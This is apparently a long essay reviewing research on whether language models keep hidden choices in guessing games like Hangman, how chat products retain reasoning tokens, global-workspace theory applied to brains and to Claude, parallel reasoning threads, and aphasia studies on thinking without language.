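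Huang and colleagues tested 17 models from 2024 and early 2025. Each trial contained an instruction to think of a number, a reply confirming that the model had done so, and a question about one number. They ran 200 separate trials for each of the ten numbers and added up the ten shares of "yes" answers. The sum was 0.05 or less for 11 of the 17 models. Seven of these had a sum of exactly zero, so they claimed to have a number and then denied all ten. (One of the 11 has a printed sum of −0.005, presumably a misprint.) Three models had sums between 0.2 and 0.65, and the other three were close to one, with sums from 0.98 to 1.2.

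The zeros occur because a model that treats each question on its own will nearly always say "no", which is the right answer nine times out of ten whatever number the question names.

A sum near one is harder to interpret. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085, mostly because it said "yes" to 7 in about 60 per cent of trials and to 6 in 20 per cent. But its sum was 2.18 when the range was one to three and 0.08 when the range was one to twenty. A host with a number in mind would have a sum of one in every range, so the 1.085 looks like a coincidence.

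A program that says "yes" to 7 and "no" to every other number would get a perfect score on this test without choosing anything. With less randomness in its sampling, the same GPT-4o version came close to this. It said "yes" to 7 in about 90 per cent of trials, and its "yes" rates for all the numbers added up to 0.985. The test can therefore detect when a model has no fixed number, but it can't show that a model has picked one freely. People are also known to favour seven, although a person who picks it could have picked another number.

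### Why the choice has to be written

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes a simpler argument that does not depend on adding up answers. A model is shown ten numbered options, told to choose one secretly, and allowed to reply only "DONE". Every run then has the same text, and because the text determines what the network computes, every run is in the same state. If the model is then asked for its choice and reports option 3 in one run and option 8 in another, the difference arose only when the program sampled the answer.

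He tried this on two open models from 2026, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and their answers were spread over the ten options. The models could keep to a secret choice once it was written in the text. When he ran the same game with a line stating that the secret choice was number 8, they gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability. In another version he let the program sample a choice and added it to the text, and later answers agreed with it in about 99 per cent of cases.

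Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" to describe researchers treating a model's later report of a choice as evidence that it had already made the choice. His example is *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a game where one model secretly picks one of ten numbers or things and another tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the first model, in the copy, what it had picked. The reported item changed at least once in nearly every game, and letting the models write reasoning tokens did not stop this. In one illustration, the reported item changes from a polar bear to a panda, although every earlier answer was true of both.

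Luo and colleagues concluded that the models' hidden goals drift. Shkolnikov found the same drift in games where no choice had ever existed, and almost none when the choice was written in the text. His explanation, that the models never made a hidden choice, is more plausible for models that answer without writing reasoning tokens. Each question prompts such a model to name something that fits the conversation so far.

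A model can still settle on an answer before writing it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports measurements of a network's internal vectors showing that the model's eventual answer, right or wrong, was already fixed before it appeared in the text. This is compatible with Shkolnikov's result, because a model can rederive an answer at every step if it follows from the text. For example, a model that has agreed to think of the capital of France without naming it can work out the answer again whenever it needs it.

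Choosing a number from one to ten is different because nothing in the text favours one option enough to decide the choice. Something has to break the tie, and the only random step in a standard language model is the sampling of a token. A model could in principle encode its choice in the wording of its reply, with "Sure!" for an even number and "Okay!" for an odd one, but the choice would then still be in the text.

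### Questions about a hidden object

The number game needs only one answer, but guessing games with many questions also test whether the answers are consistent with each other. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini play one in which the model was supposed to pick an object silently. A program then asked it up to 250 random questions, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant or longer than a tennis court. The game ended when no object on a list of 60 fit all the answers.

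A person who has an object in mind during a guessing game can answer question 200 as easily as question 1, because each answer takes a single comparison with that object. A host with no object in mind has to check each new answer against all the earlier ones, which gets harder as the game goes on. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 of its games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o finished 13.5 per cent of its games without a contradiction.

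A control experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that the missing object, which they blame for the failure, explains only a small part of it. When they told GPT-4o the object at every question, it still contradicted itself in 79 per cent of games. When they also gave it correct rankings of the objects by weight, length and so on, it did so in 72.5 per cent. The model was also unreliable at comparing things, or at making 250 comparisons in a row.

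A host can also avoid contradictions without choosing an object. In the Twenty Questions game of *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a model loses as soon as an answer contradicts what it said before, and its reply to the user's final guess must be consistent too. A model could win without picking a word by making sure that at least one word on the list still fitted after every reply, including the last.

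Huang and colleagues also adapted a magic trick. The magician asks a volunteer to think of four numbers, say 3, 8, 5 and 1, and to repeat them, which makes 3 8 5 1 3 8 5 1. The volunteer moves the first few to the end. Moving two gives 5 1 3 8 5 1 3 8. The volunteer then puts the first three anywhere in the middle, for example 8 5 5 1 3 1 3 8. The sequence now begins and ends with the same number, wherever the three went. The volunteer sets the first 8 aside, then moves and removes more numbers until only the last 8 remains. The magician asks for both numbers, and they match.

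Llama 3.1 405B did best among the models that answered without reasoning tokens, giving matching numbers in 39 of 150 trials. Most of these models did so in fewer than ten. Models that wrote reasoning tokens first did much better, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding in all 150 trials and OpenAI's o3-mini in 145. Huang and colleagues describe writing reasoning tokens as a way around the missing memory, since the tokens hold the numbers that the network cannot.

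But the trick is a poor test of whether a model kept its original numbers. The model only has to report at the end, so it can invent four numbers then, carry out all the steps in its reasoning tokens and give a correct result. Someone who knew the trick could also give a correct result by saying any number twice, without carrying out the steps.

### The Hangman theorem

In Hangman, a host thinks of a word and draws a dash for each letter. The player guesses letters, and the host fills in those that occur in the word. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) set out to prove that an ordinary chat model can't be the host.

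They define a public-only chat agent as one whose reply depends only on the visible conversation. In symbols, with Hₜ₋₁ for the conversation so far, xₜ for the player's latest message and π for the agent's odds over possible replies:

yₜ is a draw from π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

A good host should have two properties. Hidden-state consistency means that every reply is correct under the rules for one fixed secret word. Public underdetermination means that the visible conversation fits at least two words until the rules narrow it down to one. The theorem is that no public-only agent can guarantee both.

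For the proof, suppose the conversation so far fits both "planet" and "basket", and the player guesses L. If the secret is "planet", the host must put an L in second place. If it is "basket", the host must say there is no L. But the agent sees the same conversation in both cases, so its odds of giving each reply are the same, and it can't be guaranteed to give the right reply in both.

The theorem is false if taken literally. A host that always plays "planet" is a counterexample. Its replies always fit one fixed word, so it has hidden-state consistency. Until the player has guessed enough letters, the conversation also fits other words, so the host also has public underdetermination. Yet it needs no memory beyond the conversation, because it comes up with "planet" again at every turn. The proof compares a game in which the secret is "planet" with one in which it is "basket", but this host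 never plays the second game.

The theorem becomes correct if it also requires that the host be able to end up with either word after the same conversation. The proof then shows that a host can't keep a free choice between two words if nothing it reads records which one it chose. Shkolnikov reached the same conclusion for numbers.

Some models also come close to being the host that always picks "planet". When Baldelli and colleagues asked their models to reveal the secret, GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, said "planet" most often. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B favoured "python", and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models favoured "elephant" and "apple". A model that always picked the same word could host a faultless game, though anyone who played twice would know the word. So the theorem alone doesn't explain why real models fail, and part of the cause is that their picks vary from one reply to the next.

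### The Hangman experiment

To measure how often models fail, Baldelli and colleagues wrote a simple program to play against four open models from 2025. After four turns, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word. The five words they asked about all fitted the letters so far, and one was the revealed word. A model passed if it said "yes" to the word it had revealed and "no" to the other four, and had not given the secret away earlier. Each entry in the table below is a percentage of 50 games.

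| What the host could read at each turn | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| The conversation and all its earlier reasoning tokens | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| The conversation and a private note, rewritten every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

Their fix is a private note that the player never sees. After each reply, the program runs the model again with instructions to update this short note, then adds it to what the model reads on the next turn. In one game, the note contained the secret word ("puzzle"), the number of lives left, and the letters guessed. Most notes were shorter than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the length of the full reasoning.

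Four existing memory systems for chatbots, which store and look up facts from earlier conversation, passed between 0 and 14 per cent of the Hangman games, no better than using no memory system. One of them saved that the player wanted to guess the letter H, but none could save the secret word, because it had never appeared in the conversation.

With only the conversation available, the larger GPT-OSS model often said "yes" to several words, while the smaller one tended to deny all of them, including the word it had just revealed. A tendency to say "no" can therefore look like a missing memory, as it did in the number game. But the same models answered the same questions in all three rows of the table, and only the text available to them differed, so this bias can't explain the gap between the rows.

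Baldelli and colleagues repeated the test with a more practical game, in which a medical student asks about symptoms and the model plays a patient with a secret illness. The private note again raised the larger GPT-OSS model's score, from 26 to 96 per cent, but Qwen3 32B scored only 18 per cent with the note and 12 without it. Qwen3 32B often named the illness in the conversation, which a private note doesn't prevent.

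### Which products keep reasoning tokens

The second row of the table suggests that the usual chat setup causes much of the failure. A reasoning model can write down a word in its reasoning tokens before it draws the dashes. If the program then removes those tokens before the next turn, the model has to find a new word that fits.

Baldelli and colleagues observed this in Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025. The summary of its reasoning text showed that it had chosen "GALAXY". When the player guessed A, the model replied that there was none, and the new summary gave the secret word as "JUNGLE". ChatGPT and Claude also agreed to play, and all three models admitted, when pressed, that no word was written anywhere in the conversation. ChatGPT may never have chosen a word, because the model, GPT-5.1, showed no reasoning tokens for the game.

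The companies' rules for developers now differ. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide that covers GPT-5.5, describes conversations in which each step's input and output carry over but the reasoning tokens do not. Another OpenAI guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, explains that the company's servers store the reasoning tokens and that developers can refer to them in later requests. However, a developer's question on OpenAI's forum, *Responses API Context Management*, quotes the company's documentation as stating that the model isn't shown reasoning from older turns, even if a developer sends it. If the model calls other programs during a turn, the reasoning since the user's last message has to stay.

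Anthropic's system also used to ignore reasoning from previous turns, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to using Claude models through Amazon. According to a developer's notes, *lit anthropic thinking capabilities*, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and later versions of both now keep this reasoning by default, while older versions and all the smaller Haiku models keep only the last turn's. Anthropic's help pages now list "preserved thinking" as applying to Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on all developer accounts, and to Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on accounts opened since 31 August 2026.

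These rules apply to developers who build on the models, and a company's own chat app may follow different ones. If a product keeps the reasoning tokens, a model can write down its number on the first turn and read it on every later turn. From Claude 5 onwards, Anthropic has turned reasoning on by default and hidden the text unless a developer asks for it, so the player would not see the number. If Baldelli and colleagues' results carry over, such a model should be able to host Hangman most of the time, as long as it writes the word down before drawing the dashes.

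## Thinking in parallel and thinking in sequence

While a person hosting Hangman waits for the next guess, her brain keeps her upright, separates the player's voice from the traffic noise and may remind her that she left the oven on. A language model hosting the game does nothing until the guess arrives. People often describe this contrast by saying that human thought is parallel and a model's is sequential, but "parallel" can mean three different things.

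Thinking in parallel can mean that the brain runs many processes at once, that those processes continue during inner speech, or that a person can deliberately pursue several lines of thought at the same time, such as working out a tip while composing an apology. Researchers broadly agree on the first two. There is little evidence for the third, and many experiments count against it.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) opens with the example of someone reading a sentence while her brain adjusts her posture, controls her breathing and turns lines and curves into words. She notices almost none of this. Many readers also say the words silently to themselves, so their inner speech runs at the same time as these other processes.

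Background processes can also interrupt inner speech, as when a smell of burning stops a silent sentence halfway. Unbidden memories can shape the next silent sentence, as in Frankish's example of the party invitation. But much of what is processed in the background never reaches inner speech. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, mention the well-known finding that people concentrating on one thing can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit.

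### The psychological refractory period

To test whether people can make two decisions at once, psychologists give them two simple tasks that overlap in time. *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking* describes the standard design. For example, a participant hears a tone and presses a key with her left hand to report whether it was high or low. She also sees a square and presses a key with her right hand to report whether it was red or green. The researcher shows the square at the same moment as the tone or some time after it, and measures both response times.

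Participants respond to the tone about as quickly as they would if they had nothing else to do. They respond to the square more slowly, and the shorter the gap between the tone and the square, the slower they are. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period, after the brief period in which a nerve cell that has just fired cannot fire again.

*The effect of task order predictability in audio-visual dual task performance* sets out the usual explanation, which divides each task into three stages. The participant registers that the square is red in the perceptual stage, decides which key goes with red in the central stage, and presses it in the motor stage. The perceptual stages of two tasks can overlap, and so can the motor stages, but the central stage can handle only one task at a time. The decision about the square therefore has to wait for the decision about the tone.

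With P, C and M for the lengths of the three stages, and g for the gap between tone and square, the response time for the square is

RT₂ = max(P₁ + C₁ − g, P₂) + C₂ + M₂

The first term is the time by which the central stage is free and the participant has seen the colour. Suppose, in round numbers for illustration, that perception takes 100 milliseconds in both tasks, the decision 150 and the key press 100. This gives the following times in milliseconds.

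| Gap between tone and square | Response to the tone | Response to the square |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 500 |
| 50 | 350 | 450 |
| 100 | 350 | 400 |
| 150 or more | 350 | 350 |

In experiments, the delay can reach hundreds of milliseconds. *Cognitive control and meta-control in dual-task coordination* notes that it appears under many conditions, although its size varies with them.

Psychologists disagree about the cause. On the account above, the queue is built into the mind. Others think people choose to take the tasks one by one. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* contrasts these two views. A third group holds that both decisions proceed together but share a limited capacity. In that case, the response to the tone should also slow down when the square follows closely. That response usually changes very little, which favours a queue, but some studies do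 find an effect.

These tasks last less than a second, while a train of thought can last an hour, but a train of thought contains many decisions. If people can make only one decision at a time, two trains of thought have to take turns. Under the strategic account, people might be able to run both at once but don't. A practised activity such as walking interferes little with thinking because it needs few decisions, so people can walk and argue but tend to stop talking when they cross a busy road.

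### Ten bits per second

Another argument for a narrow channel comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, in which the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister surveyed how fast people perform. They found that typing, movement, perception and memory all run at about 10 bits per second, according to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), an article on brain-computer interfaces.

The figure measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, which makes the typist's rate about 10 bits per second. Finger speed probably doesn't fully explain this limit, since tasks that use other senses and muscles give similar rates.

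The estimate is limited as evidence about thought because it counts only differences that change the outcome. Hitting a key harder or blinking between keystrokes adds nothing, and neither does the brain activity that keeps the typist upright, so the estimate doesn't measure how much the brain processes. It also depends on which outcomes the researcher decides to count. If the keys belonged to a piano, pressing harder would change the music, and the same movement would carry information.

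A low rate doesn't show that thinking is sequential, because five parallel lines of thought at two bits a second each would add up to the same 10 bits a second. A sequential process can also be fast. A chatbot that writes 50 tokens a second, at about four characters per token, produces roughly 200 bits a second on the same assumptions, even though it writes the tokens one after another. Zheng and Meister's figure is good evidence that deliberate behaviour is slow, but the evidence that it happens one step at a time comes from the refractory period.

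### Global workspace theory

Global workspace theory explains why a brain that does many things at once is bad at making two decisions at once. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988, and Dehaene and Naccache worked out a version in terms of neurons with the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux. In this theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, for example for vision, language and movement, which run in parallel and largely in isolation. At any moment one piece of information wins access to a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors. The person can then talk about it, remember it or use it in a plan. According to the theory, to be conscious of something is to have it in the workspace.

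Dehaene and Naccache describe two signs of this in the brain. The first, which they call ignition, happens when a picture is just strong enough to notice. About 250 milliseconds later, activity suddenly amplifies itself and spreads across the prefrontal cortex and many other regions. A slightly weaker picture causes a small wave of activity that soon dies out. At exactly the threshold, the same picture sometimes causes ignition and sometimes doesn't, with little in between. The second sign is that the workspace holds only one thing at a time, so a second task has to wait, which would account for the refractory period.

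Competing theories exist, and even some researchers who use global workspace theory doubt that the brain is as neatly modular as it assumes. If the theory is roughly right, a silent sentence can occupy the workspace, as can an image or a pain. The processors that receive the sentence continue their own work and can replace it with something else.

### Parallel work in a forward pass

Language models also do a lot in parallel. Within a layer, all the attention operations run at once, and then so do the thousands of units in the small network that follows. The model also processes all of a question's tokens at the same time. But the layers run in order, which limits the opaque serial depth of a pass, and when the model generates text, each pass has to wait for the token from the previous one.

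A model can interrupt itself, but only at a token and only with something it can derive from the text or its weights. If it has written a wrong sum, part of the next pass may detect the error while other parts work out how to continue the sentence, and the next token may be "wait". The host's thought about her oven, by contrast, came from a process that was running alongside the game of Hangman and had nothing to do with it.

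Dehaene and Naccache consider this lack of activity between inputs a key difference between models and brains. A resting brain goes through patterns of spontaneous activity that change in sleep and under anaesthesia, and a transformer has nothing like them. But they note that successive layers can do some of what loops do in the brain, and that a model left to write without a task produces a stream of words that partly resembles mind-wandering.

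### A workspace in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that something similar to a global workspace develops in training, although nothing in the design of a transformer provides for one. They work at Anthropic and mostly studied one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They started by looking for internal activity that the model could put into words. A small change in a token's vector at any layer slightly changes the odds of every word the model might write from then on. The complete table of these small effects is a Jacobian, and Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand texts:

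J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector for token t at layer ℓ, h_final,t′ is the last layer's vector for the same token or a later one, and the average runs over all such pairs of tokens in all the texts. The method, called the Jacobian lens, multiplies a vector by J_ℓ and applies the model's own final step, which turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the vector tends to make the model write, at once or later. Averaging matters because a vector might promote a word by accident in a single text. The J-space is the part of a vector that a few of the lens's directions, usually 25 at most, can reproduce. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

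The J-space held more than the next word. Researchers told the model to think about citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" in several layers, although the model copied the sentence as usual.

They then changed the contents by swapping the J-space direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" when the model read a Spanish passage. The model said the passage was in French, and when asked how to say hello in the passage's language, it answered "Bonjour". But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently had the information in some other form, which it used for the routine job of continuing a text. This fits the theory's claim that flexible thought needs the workspace and practised skills don't.

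When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions. But on questions that need an unstated intermediate step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", the heaviest suppression brought accuracy close to zero. On school maths problems, suppression did much less damage when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer straight away. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps hold what the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

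### How narrow the model's workspace is

If the J-space is like a human workspace, it should hold only a few things at once. About 25 of its directions are active at a typical token, far more than the three or four items that most estimates give for human working memory. But many of the 25 are variations on one idea. For example, after the word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at any point, and only one or two in any layer.

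An appendix describes something close to a dual-task experiment, in which the model had to concentrate on two things while copying a sentence. Citrus fruits and farm animals interfered little with each other. At tokens where one appeared in the lens, the other did too in 46 per cent of cases, against 53 per cent in a comparison where the two came from separate prompts. Citrus fruits and the sum 3² − 2 interfered more. They shared a token in only 9 per cent of cases, against 29 per cent in the comparison, and the share of trials in which the answer to the sum appeared prominently anywhere fell from 95 to 72 per cent.

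So calculation displaces other content in the model, as a decision does in a person. But a forward pass can't run 150 milliseconds longer when the model has more to compute, so the interference appears as missing content instead of a delay. The model could also do the two tasks at different tokens of the copied sentence, as people alternate between tasks.

They also tested for ignition by giving the model sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filling the gap with a blend of the vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the model's activity followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, it stayed close to the pattern for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed.

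### Objections to the workspace finding

Dehaene and Naccache welcomed the work as a landmark, and their questions about an early draft led to some of these tests. They still think it is unclear whether the model's limits resemble those of the human workspace. They point out that the J-space has no dedicated neurons, whereas they expect the brain's workspace to have them. They also note that every earlier token stays equally available to a model, so its sense of time must be very different from ours.

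Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long are more doubtful in their reply, which appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection that Anthropic invited. They think the experiments show that some of the model's representations are privileged, meaning that the model can report them and reason with them. That is a weaker claim than that these representations form a single stream, in which each competes for entry and shapes what enters next. A full workspace would also need separate modules to broadcast to, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not find any.

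Butlin and colleagues also question the evidence for broadcasting. Directions in the J-space affect many other parts of the network, but the lens selects directions with large effects on what the model writes, so they might have little in common besides their influence. The lens can also identify only what fits in one token, and it shows "spider", "legs" and "eight" as separate items without showing how the model relates them. If the workspace holds more than single words, it could therefore be larger than the measurements suggest.

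These objections weaken the claim that Claude has the brain's architecture more than they weaken the experimental results. In one of the commentaries, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an openly available model. At the least, a model can keep a few ideas active that it isn't writing down, alongside much more processing that it cannot report. Gurnee and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the model's workspace cannot sustain and develop a thought without words beyond a single pass, whereas the human workspace can do so over any number of cycles.

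### Several reasoning threads

Some recent systems let a model write several reasoning texts at once. *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (Pan et al., 2025) gave a model a spawn command. When the model, called the parent, writes this command, the program starts several copies of it, called child threads, and each child sees only its own message from the parent. The children reason at the same time, and a join command returns their results to the parent, which then continues alone. The model decides when to split, whereas earlier systems followed a branching plan set by their developers.

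*ThreadWeaver* (2025) uses the same scheme and lists tasks that suit it, including separate cases of a proof, alternative approaches to a solution, and checks on partial results. The parent gets the children's texts in full or as a summary.

Suppose a proof needs 100 tokens of preparation, three cases of 400 tokens each and a conclusion of 200. A single thread has to write all 1,500 tokens in sequence. If three child threads work on the cases at the same time, the user waits only as long as 700 tokens take, although the computers still produce all 1,500. If each case needed the result of the one before, the child threads would save no time.

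Threads weaken the claim that a model thinks in sequence. But they make the model less like a person in one respect, because they let it follow several deliberate lines of thought at once, which people seem unable to do. The threads are more like members of a committee who work in separate rooms from written instructions and then report back.

Child threads also don't give a model the background activity that people have. Each child is as idle between tokens as a single model would be, and the parent waits until the children finish. No child can read another's text before the join. If the child working on the second case of a proof produces text after 50 tokens showing that the proof's premise is false, the other two will still continue to the end of their cases. A person who noticed the same problem while talking herself through the first case could stop mid-sentence.

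## Thinking without words

People keep their balance and recognise faces without words, but it is less obvious that they can do a sum, find a rule or judge an argument without them. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* describes two opposed views. On the cognitive conception, language is at least part of the medium of thought, and in the most extreme version some thoughts are impossible without language. On the communicative conception, language only communicates thoughts that are already formed.

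Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, defend the communicative conception. They define language as knowledge of words and grammar, whether it is used to speak, write or sign. One of their smaller arguments is that ambiguous words don't make thoughts ambiguous. The word "bank" has two meanings, but someone thinking about a river bank knows which one she means, so her thought must contain something that the word does not.

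The main argument has three premises. Some people who have lost most of their language can still reason. In people with undamaged brains, the language areas show little extra activity during reasoning. And some people report having definite thoughts without words. The argument needs all three because the first shows only that reasoning without language is possible, and people with intact language might still reason in words.

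### Reasoning after the loss of language

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, most often a stroke. In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues tested three men in their fifties, S.A., S.O. and P.R., who had extensive damage to the left side of the brain. In one test, the men heard or read a sentence such as "The man killed the lion" and chose between a picture of that event and one with the roles reversed. They scored from 32 to 49 out of 100, where guessing would give 50. None of them could put together a new clause.

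Arithmetic also depends, in a sense, on who does what to whom, because 90 − 60 and 60 − 90 contain the same numbers in different roles. The men got 40, 35 and 37 right out of 40 subtractions that mixed the two orders. They also solved most problems with brackets, such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2). Ignoring the brackets and working from left to right would give 24 instead of 6, but the men made that mistake in only four, one and two of 64 such problems.

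They were not calculating in number words either. S.A. matched spoken numbers between 20 and 100 to the right digits only 46 per cent of the time, yet he got 19 of 20 additions right, from a set that included sums like 362 + 759. He had no trouble with the digits themselves. But the men could use pencil and paper for intermediate steps, and they still understood most single words. The study is therefore strong evidence that adults can calculate without grammar, but weaker evidence that they can do so without any symbols.

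Arithmetic might be a special case, since people learn it with its own notation. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) retested S.A., now aged 78, and tested G.S., a 50-year-old man with similarly severe aphasia. The men saw how a list of numbers changed, for example from 5 7 to 7 5 7. They had to work out the rule and write the result of applying it to a new list. They then learned whether they were right and tried another list. S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. 39 of 40, similar to the results of 40 people without aphasia. On a test of choosing the missing piece of a visual pattern, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, well above the average for their ages.

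Two men are a small sample, but Kean and colleagues say that such severe aphasia is rare. They argue that people with milder aphasia would tell us less, because they might be reasoning with the language they had left. Fedorenko and colleagues also collect cases of people with severe aphasia who could plan, find their way around and work out what someone else believed.

Results from larger studies are less favourable. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, compared people with and without aphasia after a stroke on the left side of the brain. One task was to put pictures in order so that they told a story. People with aphasia earned 35 per cent of the points and the others 61 per cent. In a card-sorting test where the rule keeps changing without warning, people with aphasia worked out 2.6 of the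 six rules on average, against 4.4 for the others. People with worse comprehension tended to do worse.

Baldo and colleagues suspect that damage to language also disrupts inner speech. But they add that people who mainly have trouble producing speech may keep their inner speech, which could explain why some of them reason well. In one study they cite, 82 per cent of participants with aphasia said they could hear the word they wanted in their heads but couldn't say it. The possibility of preserved inner speech is a reasonable objection to some of the case studies. It fits S.A. less well, because he couldn't tell who killed whom in a five-word sentence, and it is hard to see how he could have composed useful sentences silently.

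Kean and colleagues explain the group results by anatomy. A stroke that damages the language areas often damages neighbouring areas too, so language and reasoning would decline together even if they were separate. Baldo and colleagues accounted for the size of the damage, but two people can have equally large damage in different places. On a picture task that needs less reasoning, their participants with aphasia scored 49 per cent and the others 69. That gap was not statistically significant, but it is not much smaller than the gap in the story task, which makes their comparison less clear.

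Someone who reasons well with almost no grammar shows that grammar isn't necessary for reasoning. Language may still help most people reason, and an average decline in reasoning across a large group of people with impaired language would fit that.

### Language areas during reasoning

Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. The exact position of the language areas differs from person to person, so researchers locate them in each participant by finding the places that respond more when the person reads sentences than strings of made-up words. These areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, form the language network. Researchers can then measure the same areas during other tasks. Fedorenko and colleagues review studies in which the network responded little or not at all to arithmetic, computer code, working-memory tasks and thinking about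 other people's beliefs.

The main gap was formal logic, which Kean and colleagues tested in 29 adults, each of whom did some or all of the tasks. For each task, they compared a demanding condition with an easier one that was otherwise as similar as possible.

| Demanding condition, compared with the easier one | Extra response of the language network (per cent signal change) |
|---|---|
| Reading sentences, compared with strings of made-up words | 1.55 |
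| Working out a number rule, compared with applying a known one | 0.26 |
| Hard logical arguments, compared with easy ones | −0.04 |
| Hard visual patterns, compared with easy ones | 0.15 |

Only the top two differences were statistically reliable. Even while participants worked out a number rule, their language network responded no more strongly than it did to made-up words, which suggests that they weren't talking themselves through the problem in full sentences.

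The logical arguments did activate the language network, because participants had to read them. In an easy one, the premises were that a large block is never yellow and that the block was large, and the conclusion was that it wasn't yellow. In a harder one, the rule was the same but the block was yellow, and the conclusion was that it wasn't large. Participants made more mistakes on the harder kind and took longer over them, but the added difficulty increased activity only in other parts of the frontal and parietal lobes, not in the language areas.

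Kean and colleagues acknowledge that functional MRI is slow and could miss a brief use of words. The language network can also be active during nonverbal tasks. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, healthy participants looked at drawings of one figure doing something to another and judged whether the event was plausible. Their language areas responded to the drawings, but less than to sentences. S.A. and P.R. could judge such drawings almost as well as people without aphasia. Healthy people may therefore use the language system for some tasks that the brain can do without it.

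### Unsymbolized thinking

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt asks people to carry a beeper that sounds at random moments. They write down what they were experiencing just before each beep, and he later interviews them about it in detail. One participant, whom he calls Abigail, was wondering whether a friend would pick her up in his car or his pickup truck. She was sure of the question and of both alternatives, but she found no words in her mind and no image of either vehicle. Hurlburt calls this unsymbolized thinking.

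The main worry about the method, which the review *Inner Speech* mentions, is that long and repeated interviews may shape what people report. The philosopher Edouard Machery has made a more general point, that people can observe what a thought is about but not what it is made of. He used this to argue that hearing an inner voice doesn't prove that we think in language, but it applies equally to the claim that people who hear no inner voice think without language.

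Two other philosophers, Agustín Vicente and Fernando Martínez-Manrique, suggest that an unsymbolized thought is interrupted inner speech. On a standard account of speaking, a person first settles on a concept, then finds the word for it and the word's place in a sentence, then its sounds, and finally the movements of the mouth. If the process stopped before the sounds, the person would have a meaning with the structure of a sentence but would hear nothing. Abigail's thought would then come from the language system after all. The imaging results count somewhat against this as a general account of reasoning, but they come from people solving assigned problems, which may differ from wondering about a friend's truck.

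Reports like Abigail's therefore show that people can think something definite without experiencing words. They are weak evidence that the brain did so without using its language system. The aphasia cases are much better evidence for that.

### What words might add

The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that much thinking happens without language, but he argues that inner speech lets the mind's separate faculties share information. In his 2002 paper *The cognitive functions of language*, he proposes that the faculties for matters such as space, colour and other people cannot use each other's output directly. The language faculty can combine their outputs in one sentence, such as "The toy is to the left of the blue wall." When a person says this silently, she also hears it inwardly, and the faculties receive the combined thought as if it had come from outside.

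His best evidence was an experiment on how people get their bearings. Someone watches a researcher hide a toy in one corner of a rectangular white room, then spins around with eyes closed. The room's shape narrows the search to two corners, for example those with a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right. If one short wall is blue, that wall shows which of the two is correct. Adults use the blue wall, but toddlers in a small room searched both corners about equally.

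In 1999, Linda Hermer-Vazquez, Elizabeth Spelke and Alla Katsnelson had adults do this while repeating a recorded passage aloud as they heard it, which occupies the language system. They also divided their searches between the two corners. Adults who clapped along with a rhythm instead still used the blue wall. The researchers concluded that adults need language to combine the shape of a room with the colour of a wall.

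Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe repeated the experiment in 2008 and got the same result only when they didn't tell participants clearly what the task was. With explicit instructions, adults used the blue wall even while repeating speech. A spatial task without words interfered at least as much as repeating speech, and in a larger room neither task interfered. Toddlers also did better in a larger room, and other researchers have found that monkeys and fish can use a coloured wall together with the shape of an enclosure. According to Baldo and colleagues, a study of five people with aphasia found that language wasn't critical to the task but probably helped.

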